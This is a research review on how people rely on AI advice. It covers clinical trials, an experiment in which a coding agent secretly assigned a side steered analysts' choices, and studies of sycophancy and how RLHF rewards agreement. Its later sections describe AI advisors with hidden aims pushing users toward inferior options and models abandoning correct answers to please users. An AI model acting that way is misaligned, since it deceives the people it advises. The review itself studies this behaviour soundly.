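The doctors in these medical experiments got no feedback that could have shown them the AI was unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians such feedback. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless because both groups had the same chance of recovery. Physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

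| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| Share of "highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| Share of "less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness for "less sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
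| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, following the labels meant withholding a useful drug. If the physicians had treated the second group as often as the first, about five more of its 30 patients would have recovered. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, but the physicians still rated it as moderately effective for both groups.

Part of the explanation is that physicians who followed the label saw little evidence against it. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, and so had little chance to notice that such patients recovered just as often without the drug. But scarce evidence can't fully explain the result, because the average physician also left about 19 "less sensitive" patients untreated, of whom about 13 recovered, and still gave the drug a rating of 47 for that group.

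The AI labels account for only the gap of about 20 points between the two groups, because people overrate useless treatments even without AI, particularly when most patients get better anyway. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among internet users, using a classification that they did not explicitly attribute to an AI. The physicians may have trusted the labels because they looked like an established medical classification, which doctors learn to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. Nobody told these physicians whether the AI had been validated. It was reasonable for them to follow the labels at first, but most continued even as the outcomes gave them growing reason to stop.

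### Whether the AI label matters

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study of whether the source of advice matters to internal medicine faculty. The doctors rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed the advice came from.

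These doctors would have followed a colleague as readily as they followed the AI, so they did not show automation bias in the strict sense. This is only partly reassuring, because a doctor who accepts a confident specialist's opinion too easily will do the same with an AI's. Doctors who treat the two alike may also check an AI only for the mistakes colleagues make, such as misreading a muscle test, and miss errors that colleagues are much less likely to make, such as citing a test that never took place.

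The public may be slightly more sensitive to the source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports a survey experiment in which about 1,500 people judged health advice from a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. The source accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how credible they found the advice and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought a character in the scenario should take it.

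### Time, experience and liability

If the label matters so little, other pressures, such as time, may explain why some people follow AI advice more than others. In the pathology study, half of the assessments had a 10-second countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its prediction), the experts' reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. The number of correct judgments lost to wrong predictions was the same in both conditions, at 19 out of 280. The average error in those cases grew from 19 points to 28 with the countdown, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But with only 19 cases in each condition and widely scattered errors, that difference is less than one and a half times its standard error and could easily be chance.

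The rise in reliance is better supported, and it fits the finding by Rastogi and colleagues that people with more time rejected more of an AI's wrong predictions. But Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied on automation more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. A countdown may also poorly reproduce the pressure of a busy clinic, which comes from the number of patients waiting.

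Time pressure can also stop people from consulting an AI. In part of the city manager experiment, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's recommendation. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. In many of the other rounds, they tried to enter the code but failed. With a ten-character code and eight seconds to enter it, 31 of 58 attempts were late or contained a mistake. So workload might make people rely more on an AI whose advice is already on the screen, but less on one that takes effort to use.

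Experience offers some protection. In the pathology study, the most experienced experts scored about 0.18 lower on the reliance scale than the least experienced, other things being equal. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists less than that of their juniors, though the drop was still large. The wider literature is less clear. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* covers 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' use of AI advice. Four found that experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and seven found no clear relationship.

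The link between confidence and reliance is harder to interpret. Pathology experts who felt surer of their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less. Those who felt surer of their assisted estimates relied on it more, but they rated their confidence after seeing the AI's prediction. Confidence may have made them follow the AI, or moving close to its prediction may have made them confident. The latter would be another case of the illusion of confirmation that Koehler and Beauregard found among their students.

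Doctors also have to consider how others will judge them if treatment goes wrong. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a case where a doctor's treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, jurors were more lenient toward a doctor who accepted the advice than toward one who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, jurors showed no similar leniency toward a doctor who rejected it and gave standard care. A doctor worried about lawsuits therefore has some reason to follow an AI that recommends standard care, even when the patient seems to be an exception.

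Colleagues' opinions, by contrast, put pressure on doctors not to use AI. Medical Economics (2025) reports an experiment in which 276 clinicians read about a doctor managing a patient's diabetes. They tended to see the doctor as less capable if the doctor used AI to make the decision. Neither experiment measured whether these pressures change what doctors do with AI advice, though an effect of liability on reliance is plausible. A study could test for this effect fairly easily by telling some doctors, before they answer, that a record will show every case in which they overruled the AI.

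### Over-reliance and under-reliance in the same people

The same person can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports an experiment in which clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images, saw an AI's diagnosis, and answered again. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, and it was right in 379 and wrong in 16. They rejected it in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was correct in only 33 of those.

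Over-reliance therefore led these clinicians to miss at most 16 correct diagnoses, and under-reliance up to 71. The exact figure for under-reliance depends on how often the AI was right when they rejected its advice and ended up wrong. After a disagreement, they followed at least 84% of the AI's correct diagnoses and at most 33% of its incorrect ones, which gives a discrimination ability of at least about 1.4. They could tell good advice from bad fairly well, but would have done better if they had accepted more of the AI's advice.

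Seniority didn't solve the problem. When the otology professors disagreed with the AI, they accepted its diagnosis 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. But they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected its diagnosis, so a good deal of their greater independence was misplaced confidence.

The same experiment shows that not every correct answer lost after AI advice is due to over-reliance. Across 1,300 assessments, 46 correct initial diagnoses became wrong after the clinicians saw the AI's output, and 384 wrong ones became right. In 33 of those 46 cases, the clinician had initially agreed with the AI and then switched to a different diagnosis. At most 13 can have come from following wrong advice, so attributing all 46 to automation bias would overstate it more than threefold.

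Much of the balance between rejecting correct advice and accepting wrong advice depends on the AI's accuracy rather than the person's behavior. A hypothetical clinician might accept 80% of an AI's advice when they disagree, without being able to tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, the clinician will reject 18 correct answers and accept 8 wrong ones. If it is right in only 40, the clinician will reject 8 correct answers and accept 48 wrong ones. The clinician would seem stubborn in the first case and too trusting in the second, despite accepting advice at the same rate in both.

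This helps to explain why two trials with similar written cases point in opposite directions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 50 American doctors access to a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that these doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors with conventional resources only, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. These doctors gained little from good advice, while in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors lost a lot when half of the advice in one group was bad. Rejecting good advice may not fully explain the American result, however, because some doctors may never have asked the model the questions that would have drawn out its best answers.

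Some features of a task seem to make over-reliance or under-reliance more likely. A run of correct answers at the start encourages people to stop checking, an effect the mammogram experiment was designed to produce. Advice that is hard to verify has a similar effect. According to *Black Box Warning*, clinicians reviewing computer readings of electrocardiograms accepted wrong diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat a quarter of the time, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. Under-reliance is more likely when people have a firm opinion and no way to learn that it is worse than the AI's. In the pension experiment, participants who wrongly believed that their own portfolio was better than the AI's in every respect revised it as much as others did, but moved less toward the AI's recommendation.

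Most of these experiments use written cases or single images, with wrong advice far more common than a hospital would tolerate. In ordinary practice the effect may be smaller, or harder to see. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that looked for signs that specialists were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A statistical classifier was barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This makes wholesale copying unlikely. But such a comparison would show almost no trace of a doctor who accepts one wrong diagnosis in fifty, or of one who reads the chatbot's assessment, finds it plausible, and writes the same conclusion in their own words.

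## How AI agents move experts' judgment calls

Many expert decisions have several defensible answers, unlike a pathologist's estimate of the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, which has one correct answer. An economist studying whether a farming programme works can measure crops per hectare or crops per dollar spent, and a competent colleague might choose either. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin point out in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that over-reliance and under-reliance are defined only where there is a correct answer, so an economist who agrees with an AI's choice between these measures can't be said to have over-relied on it. They also argue that judgment calls like this one are becoming a larger part of expert work, as AI takes on tasks whose results people can check.

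### Measuring influence with a coin flip

Researchers can still measure an AI's influence on a judgment call by choosing at random which option the AI favours. Suppose the options are A and B, and a coin flip for each participant determines which of them the AI argues for. The coin has no connection with anyone's skill or taste, so the two groups should differ, on average, only in the advice they get. The AI's influence is then

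share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B

If 93% choose A in the first group and 21% in the second, the effect is 72 percentage points. A's initial popularity doesn't account for this difference, because it raises both shares.

In this example, 93% of the first group and 79% of the second went with the AI, an average of 86%. Some of these people would have made the same choice whichever side the AI took. If nobody picked an option just because the AI opposed it, the AI's side determined 72% of all choices. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and the coin happened to put the AI on the person's side in half of those cases.

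The pension experiment, with its two randomly assigned portfolios, worked in much the same way. Both experiments compared two opposing recommendations, so neither shows what people would have chosen without advice.

### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues used this method to study Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic. An AI agent carries out work in many steps, such as writing and running the code for a statistical analysis. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the coding while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

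Fifty analysts spent about an hour evaluating an advisory service for an invented farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined the service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4%, but had not defined productivity. All the analysts had passed a test of causal inference, the methods for estimating a programme's effect. Most had a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, though nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The analysts were new to agriculture.

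Each analyst had to make four analytical decisions and then a recommendation.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison | Changes over time in farms that joined and farms that did not | Productivity levels in the two groups, with statistical adjustment |
| Farms covered | Farms that joined | All member farms |
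| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | Discontinue it |

According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, each analytical choice could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold.

A coin flip for each decision determined which side the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

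On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, an effect of 72 percentage points. The effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points (p = 0.069). A gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if the agent's side made no difference. The result is compatible with no effect or with one about twice as large. The agent's side also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy at odds with their own estimate, but the evidence for this is weaker still (p = 0.110).

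The agent's smaller effect on the recommendation is not very reassuring. By that stage the analysts had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so they had less left to decide. An agent could settle the outcome earlier by arguing for the measure that gives a benefit of 5% rather than the one that gives 2%. In an exploratory analysis, the sides the agent was assigned on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The exact figure is uncertain because there were at most 50 analysts.

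### How far the result reaches

Herdağdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had already started. Registering a plan limits researchers' freedom to pick whichever analysis gives the best result. The delay matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but it matters more for the two borderline results.

The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, and an agent instructed to take sides. Ordinary agents may push less hard, but they are not neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without those instructions, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, so many teams using the same agent could reach the same conclusions just because of its default preferences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative researchers early that year and found that 20% used coding agents more than once a week.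 The survey recruited people for a study that offered free access to such a tool, so the share among all researchers may have been lower.

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. However, a moderate protective effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 50, particularly since all the participants had passed the same test.

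Working with the agent may also have had a large benefit. Serious errors of method or coding appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent (about three of 50) and 55% of those done without it (about six of 11), and the median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI. According to 新智元, the 11 people who did so had chosen to. People who decline to use an agent may differ from the rest in skill, motivation or how current their methods are. The gap is wide enough that the agent probably did help with coding, but the size of the gap isn't a reliable estimate of the agent's effect.

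An analyst could thus do sounder technical work with the agent and still let it make the choices that determined the answer. A reviewer looking only for mistakes would not flag those choices, because both options were defensible.

### Persuasion or going along

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded the analysts or they simply went along with it. The best evidence for persuasion comes from decisions on which an analyst had already taken a side. When the agent then argued for the opposite side, 60% switched. The rate was 53 percentage points lower when the agent agreed with them, which implies that only about 7% switched in that case. Several of the medical experiments did not compare cases where the agent disagreed with cases where it agreed.

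The 60% comes from few cases, though. In 77% of the 200 decisions, the agent stated its side before the analyst had taken a position, so the analyst spoke first in at most about 46. Analysts may also switch out of deference, because they assume the agent knows the data better, without finding its argument especially good.

Other observations fit better with the analysts going along with the agent. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and the analysts often didn't ask. However, saying nothing doesn't prove they were passive, since a person can read an argument, find it convincing and move on.

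KIberblick compares the agent's early statement of its side to an anchor. The comparison partly fits, because many analysts probably had no opinion before they read the agent's. But nobody has worked out how much weight an honest argument for a defensible option deserves, so the trial can't show how much of the agent's influence was anchoring.

Two more groups would help separate the explanations. One could work with an agent that states its preferred option without giving reasons, and the other with an agent that makes the same arguments without stating a preference. If the stated preference alone moved analysts by nearly 72 points, most of them were probably deferring to the agent. The pension experiment, in which a written rationale made no detectable difference, is weak evidence that they were.

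Even if the arguments alone explain the analysts' choices, those choices were a weak check on the agent. Whether analysts heard the case for yield per hectare or for yield per unit of cost, most chose the measure they heard argued for. Many would presumably have chosen the other measure if they had been randomly assigned the other case. If the agent presented the best argument for each option, as Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest, the analysts' choice would at least depend on comparing the two.

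Each analyst may still have been reasonable to follow the agent. It had examined the data and argued honestly, and the analysts neither suspected nor had reason to suspect that its side had been chosen at random. But this creates a problem for the board, which would take an analyst's signature as a sign that a qualified person had made these choices independently.

### How people account for the influence

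After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, in some cases almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's (52%). Analysts who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts.

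The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it first appears, because people who explain why they chose a statistical method usually give their reasons and leave out who suggested it. An analyst might repeat a colleague's argument without naming the colleague, while still remembering where it came from. The 52% is also hard to interpret, because the analysts were rating their ownership of the recommendation. The agent's direct influence on the recommendation was small and uncertain, so this was the decision they had the best claim to own.

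The figures do show that a reader of these justifications could not have detected the agent's influence. Turner (2026) similarly concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on an AI gives an incomplete picture of its effect. He worries about analyses that look sound but depend on choices the analysts barely considered.

Experts were poor at recognising such influence long before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes an experiment in which researchers showed listings with manipulated prices to estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience. The listed price swayed their valuations as much as it swayed those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features, the neighbourhood and their own judgment. They may have found their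 denial easy to believe because they had more plausible reasons to offer than the students did.

### Advisors with a hidden aim

The agent in the farming trial argued honestly for two acceptable options. In September 2026, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which AI advisors secretly promoted worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment in detail.

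The 233 participants considered everyday financial and emotional decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. For each decision, the researchers had designed one of four options to be the best under the conditions described. Inferior options included a product that did not exist, a subscription that was hard to leave and, in the emotional cases, avoidance or self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

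One advisor was neutral. A second had a hidden instruction that in effect gave it 100 points if the participant ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best. A third had the same aim, plus a set of established influence tactics. All three had the participant's personality profile.

The two advisors with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. Preference for inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

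Most participants still found these advisors helpful. In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% said so of the two, compared with 97.5% for the neutral advisor. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 86.5% and 76%, compared with 87% for the neutral advisor. A rating of "helpful" is therefore almost no evidence of an advisor's aims. If an advisor is equally likely to be neutral or to have a hidden aim, then by Bayes' rule, a user's rating of "helpful" raises the probability that it is neutral from 50% to between 50% and 55%, depending on the scenario and the type of advisor.

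Participants may have had good reasons for their ratings, since a conversation can clarify a problem or offer comfort even if its recommendation is poor. Some also remarked, unprompted, that the advisor might have an ulterior motive. The decisions were hypothetical, so nobody lost money by preferring the worse fitness tracker, and people spending their own money might check whether the product exists.

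The influence tactics did not reliably add to the effect of the hidden aim. This fits the farming trial, where the agent also shifted people's judgments substantially using only ordinary arguments for one side. If this holds more widely, searching for manipulative language would miss much of the influence that matters.

### Delegating the decision itself

The analysts in the farming trial knew which four choices they had to make, but in a less structured task, a person may not realise that the agent has made a choice. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, a study of 20 professionals at a large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers. The participants said their thoughts aloud as they worked with a coding agent for 30 minutes.

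Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the written brief explained, so participants had to construct a substitute. There is no single correct substitute, but it is clearly a mistake to predict the substitute from the same data used to define it. For example, if an agent labels employees who attend few meetings as "likely to leave" and then uses meeting attendance to predict who will leave, the model only reproduces the agent's definition, and its high accuracy is meaningless. In the researchers' pilot tests, the agent made this mistake by default.

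Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models contained the error. None of the people who produced those 11 models noticed it, including the four whom Ma and colleagues classed as experts from their self-rated skills and experience. Only two participants in the study recognised or deliberately avoided the error, and both were data scientists. Afterwards, four of seven experts could explain which variables their model used, compared with one of ten novices.

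Expertise made more difference here than in the farming trial. Experts scored 51% on average for understanding their own work, compared with 22% for novices. Expertise probably mattered more because this group ranged from designers with almost no training in data analysis to senior data scientists, whereas all of the farming analysts had passed a test in the relevant methods. Still, three of the eight experts scored zero. One of them had handed the job to several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result.

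People who kept more of the work for themselves tended to understand it better but complete less of it. Their involvement, rated on a five-level scale, had a correlation of 0.73 with understanding and −0.59 with completion. The seven participants who understood their work best had finished 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whom the researchers could score. One data scientist explained starting alone by saying, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it." This participant had a perfect score for understanding but had completed only an eighth of the task.

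These correlations don't show that doing more of the work produces understanding, because Ma and colleagues did not assign anyone to delegate more or less, and people who already understood the problem had more to contribute. The study had 20 participants, and they present their findings as hypotheses. It is clearer that trust was a poor guide to quality, since participants who were more comfortable delegating to AI before the session felt more confident in their output afterwards, but their work was neither more complete nor more valid.

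People also misjudged their own involvement. Before the session, participants rated on the same five-level scale how much control they usually keep when they work with an agent. Seven of the 12 novices claimed more involvement than the researchers then observed, and none claimed less. Experts erred in both directions. Part of the gap may be due to the task, since the ratings described people's usual work and many novices had never built such a model. But when participants rated their involvement again at the end, only four of the 20 changed their answer, three of them upward.

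## How a user's opinion moves an AI's advice

People often give their opinion when they ask an AI a question, and the answer then tends to move toward that opinion. This shift is called sycophancy when it makes the answer less accurate. Sycophancy may explain why GPT-4 repeated doctors' diagnoses in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

The basic test uses the two separate conversations described earlier. In the first, a researcher asks a model for the capital of Australia. In the second, the researcher asks the same question and adds "I think the answer is Sydney". If the model answers Canberra the first time and Sydney the second, the opinion changed the answer.

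As with human judges, a shift toward the user's opinion isn't necessarily a fault, because the user may be right. If the model had first answered Sydney and the user had suggested Canberra, the shift would have corrected an error. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic. The user must express a belief, preference or self-image, the response must shift toward it, and the shift must make the response less sound. Comforting an upset user isn't sycophantic by this rule, but praising a business plan without mentioning its obvious flaw is, even if every sentence is true. The third condition takes judgment to apply, and so far the rule has had only a pilot test on 48 items.

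### Sorting the shifts

With factual questions, researchers can check both the user's claim and the answer the model gives without seeing that claim. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, did this with 42,608 short questions and 14 models that anyone can download. Each model answered every question without a user opinion, with a correct one and with an incorrect one, and the researchers worded the opinions in 21 ways. They used six measures, shown here with averages across all models.

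| Measure | Unprompted answer | User's opinion | What the measure counts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | Right | Wrong | Answers that become wrong | 19.5% |
| Regression rate | Right | Right | Answers that become wrong | 4.5% |
| Correction rate | Wrong | Right | Answers that become right | 52.8% |
| Self-correction rate | Wrong | Wrong | Answers that become right | 9.6% |
| Correct stability | Right | Wrong / right | Answers that stay right | 80.5% / 95.5% |
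| Incorrect stability | Wrong | Wrong / right | Answers that stay wrong | 90.4% / 47.2% |

Each rate is a share of the cases in its row. If a model answers 100 questions correctly on its own and gets 20 of them wrong after users give incorrect opinions, its sycophancy rate is 20%. The two stability measures can be calculated from the other four. The averages weight the nine topics equally, although nearly half the questions were about science. Weighting topics by their number of questions would lower the average sycophancy rate to about 18%.

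The regression rate shows that not every change is deference, because a model that abandons a right answer just after the user has endorsed it can't be following the user. Some answers change only because the prompt has changed, which may also explain part of the 19.5%.

The models distinguished good suggestions from bad ones to some extent. They moved to the right answer in 52.8% of cases where only the user was right, and away from it in 19.5% of cases where only the model was right, which gives a discrimination ability of about 0.9. The clinicians who diagnosed ear diseases with an AI's help scored at least 1.4, though on a very different task. The models' score may not reflect much assessment of the user's claims, since a model is probably less sure of its wrong answers and therefore more likely to change them.

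Wording made a large difference. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" and X was wrong, accuracy fell from about 57% to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an unnamed expert was the next most damaging wording and lowered accuracy by 16 points. Users who said they were not very sure had the least influence. It hardly mattered whether users claimed expertise, said they would evaluate the response or begged the model not to let them down. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that "we" may change the task, so that the model continues the user's line of thought instead of answering independently.

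Some of the supposedly wrong suggestions were also defensible. When asked what sort of creature a water moccasin is, models that had answered correctly changed their answer in 84% of responses. Seo and colleagues explain that in questions like this the suggestion sometimes names a broader or narrower category, such as snake, reptile or viper. A water moccasin is all three, so a model that switches from one to another still gives a true answer.

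Larger models gave up right answers less often, with most of the improvement between 1 and 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They were no better at correcting their own errors when the user was also wrong. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites early research in which sycophantic behaviour tended to increase with model size.

### What newer models do

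The best-known figures from education come from *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025), which tested five now-old OpenAI models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families on 14,042 exam questions. Some prompts began with a student's suggestion, such as asking whether a particular option was correct, or with two options the student was considering. Mentioning the right answer raised accuracy by up to 14.7 percentage points, and mentioning wrong ones lowered it by up to 15. A student who already knew the answer could therefore get much better help than one who didn't.

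Both extremes came from GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model in its family. The gap between helpful and harmful suggestions was about 30 points for that model and 8 for GPT-4o. The full-size GPT-4.1 was also less steady than the older GPT-4o, switching to an option the student had mentioned in 6.2% of cases, compared with 4.4% for GPT-4o.

Newer models still shift, some of them a great deal. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two Claude models from Anthropic on multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, the user always contradicted the model's initial answer and was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Comparing these rates with Arvin's can't show that sycophancy has grown, because the newer test was harsher. Its wrong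 suggestions were the ones another model had found most plausible.

Longer conversations give users more chances to press their view. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models over several turns and found sycophantic failures in 26% of cases for Grok 4.6, 27% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five of the eight failed in about half of cases or more. Telling the models to put accuracy first sharply reduced these failures, but it made most of them worse at giving users the validation they deserved.

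Some developers seem to have made progress. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how far models defer to users on 246 propositions about subjects such as history, nutrition and the paranormal. Grok-4-1-fast scored 84 and the later Grok 4.6 scored 34. GPT-5.4 scored 32 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18. Claude Fable 5 scored 19, no better than the older Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 17.

But rankings can reverse from one test to another. On the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest score, 12, and Gemini 3 Flash had one of the highest, 70. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, reports sycophancy rates of roughly 40 to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 to 24% for Gemini 3 Flash. So a low score on one test is weak evidence that a model will resist its users' opinions elsewhere.

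Models seem most open to influence when they are unsure. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) examined how initially uncertain answers changed after a user stated a false belief. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, 56.1% of such answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 39.8% of those from ByteDance's Doubao became wrong answers that matched the user's belief. Seo and colleagues likewise found the highest sycophancy rate on the hardest questions, where users presumably need advice most.

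### Judgments of the user's own conduct

Users also ask for opinions on things they have done, and there is no answer key for checking those opinions. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy in such cases in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*. They took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Seven models first commented on each post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as a message from the user.

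Models often criticised the narrator but not the user for the same act. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped 27.7% of its critical judgments when the user was the one who had acted, the smallest share of any model, and a Llama model dropped 46.3%, the largest. Changes in the other direction were much rarer. On 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions, the models moved from disagreement to partial agreement, or from partial agreement to full agreement or no stance, but very rarely from disagreement to full agreement.

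One weakness of the comparison is that the first prompt asked the model to comment on the narrator's actions, while the second contained only the post. Some judgments may have disappeared because the second prompt didn't explicitly request one, and a response that took no position on the user's conduct would not count as criticism. Adding "Please comment on my actions" to the second prompt would have tested whether the missing request contributed to the difference.

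A further experiment avoids this problem. Li, Menon and colleagues added a note about the user's recent mood to a message and compared the replies with those to the same message without the note. Mentioning loneliness raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, distress by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. Loneliness is not evidence of whether the user treated someone badly, so it is hard to justify changing the verdict because of it. It could easily justify a gentler tone, but the researchers scored tone separately from the verdict.

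On the opinion posts, mentioning negative feelings mostly led models to take no position, which Li, Menon and colleagues call evasive sycophancy. With a note about anger, the share of GPT-4o's disagreements that changed to no stance rose by 63 points, though this is based on only about 38 posts. Evasion is harder for a user to notice than flattery because the reply can look balanced while leaving out the criticism.

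Training a model to be warm can have a similar effect on factual answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2026, compared models before and after such training. Warmth training increased errors even when users expressed no opinion, so sycophancy accounts for only part of the damage. The training's estimated effect was about twice as large when users stated a belief (0.22 against 0.11 in the researchers' statistical model). When users expressed sadness, models also became less accurate and more likely to agree with false beliefs, and warmth training amplified this.

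### How training rewards agreement

Developers commonly train chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high scores.

An AI can learn a preference for agreement from the human ratings used to train it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) start from a 2023 finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to favour answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Raters may find such answers kinder, or they may share the user's misconception. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

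The reward model turns these choices into scores, usually by assuming that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 60% of the time, the agreeing answer's score must be higher by the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. In the idealised case, training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × 0.41), where β measures how strongly training favours high scores.

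Suppose a model initially agrees with a certain false belief 20% of the time. Training with β at 1 raises this to 27%. Training with β at 5 raises it to 65%, so a mild preference among raters becomes the model's usual behaviour. The effect is much smaller when the model is already nearly certain of the truth. If agreement starts at 1%, training with β at 5 raises it to only about 7%.

The strength of raters' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but choose correction 99% of the time in the tenth. Raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, but correction gets the higher average score because the tenth preference is so strong. Training would then make the model slightly less sycophantic.

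Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often real reward models favour agreement. For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the results more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

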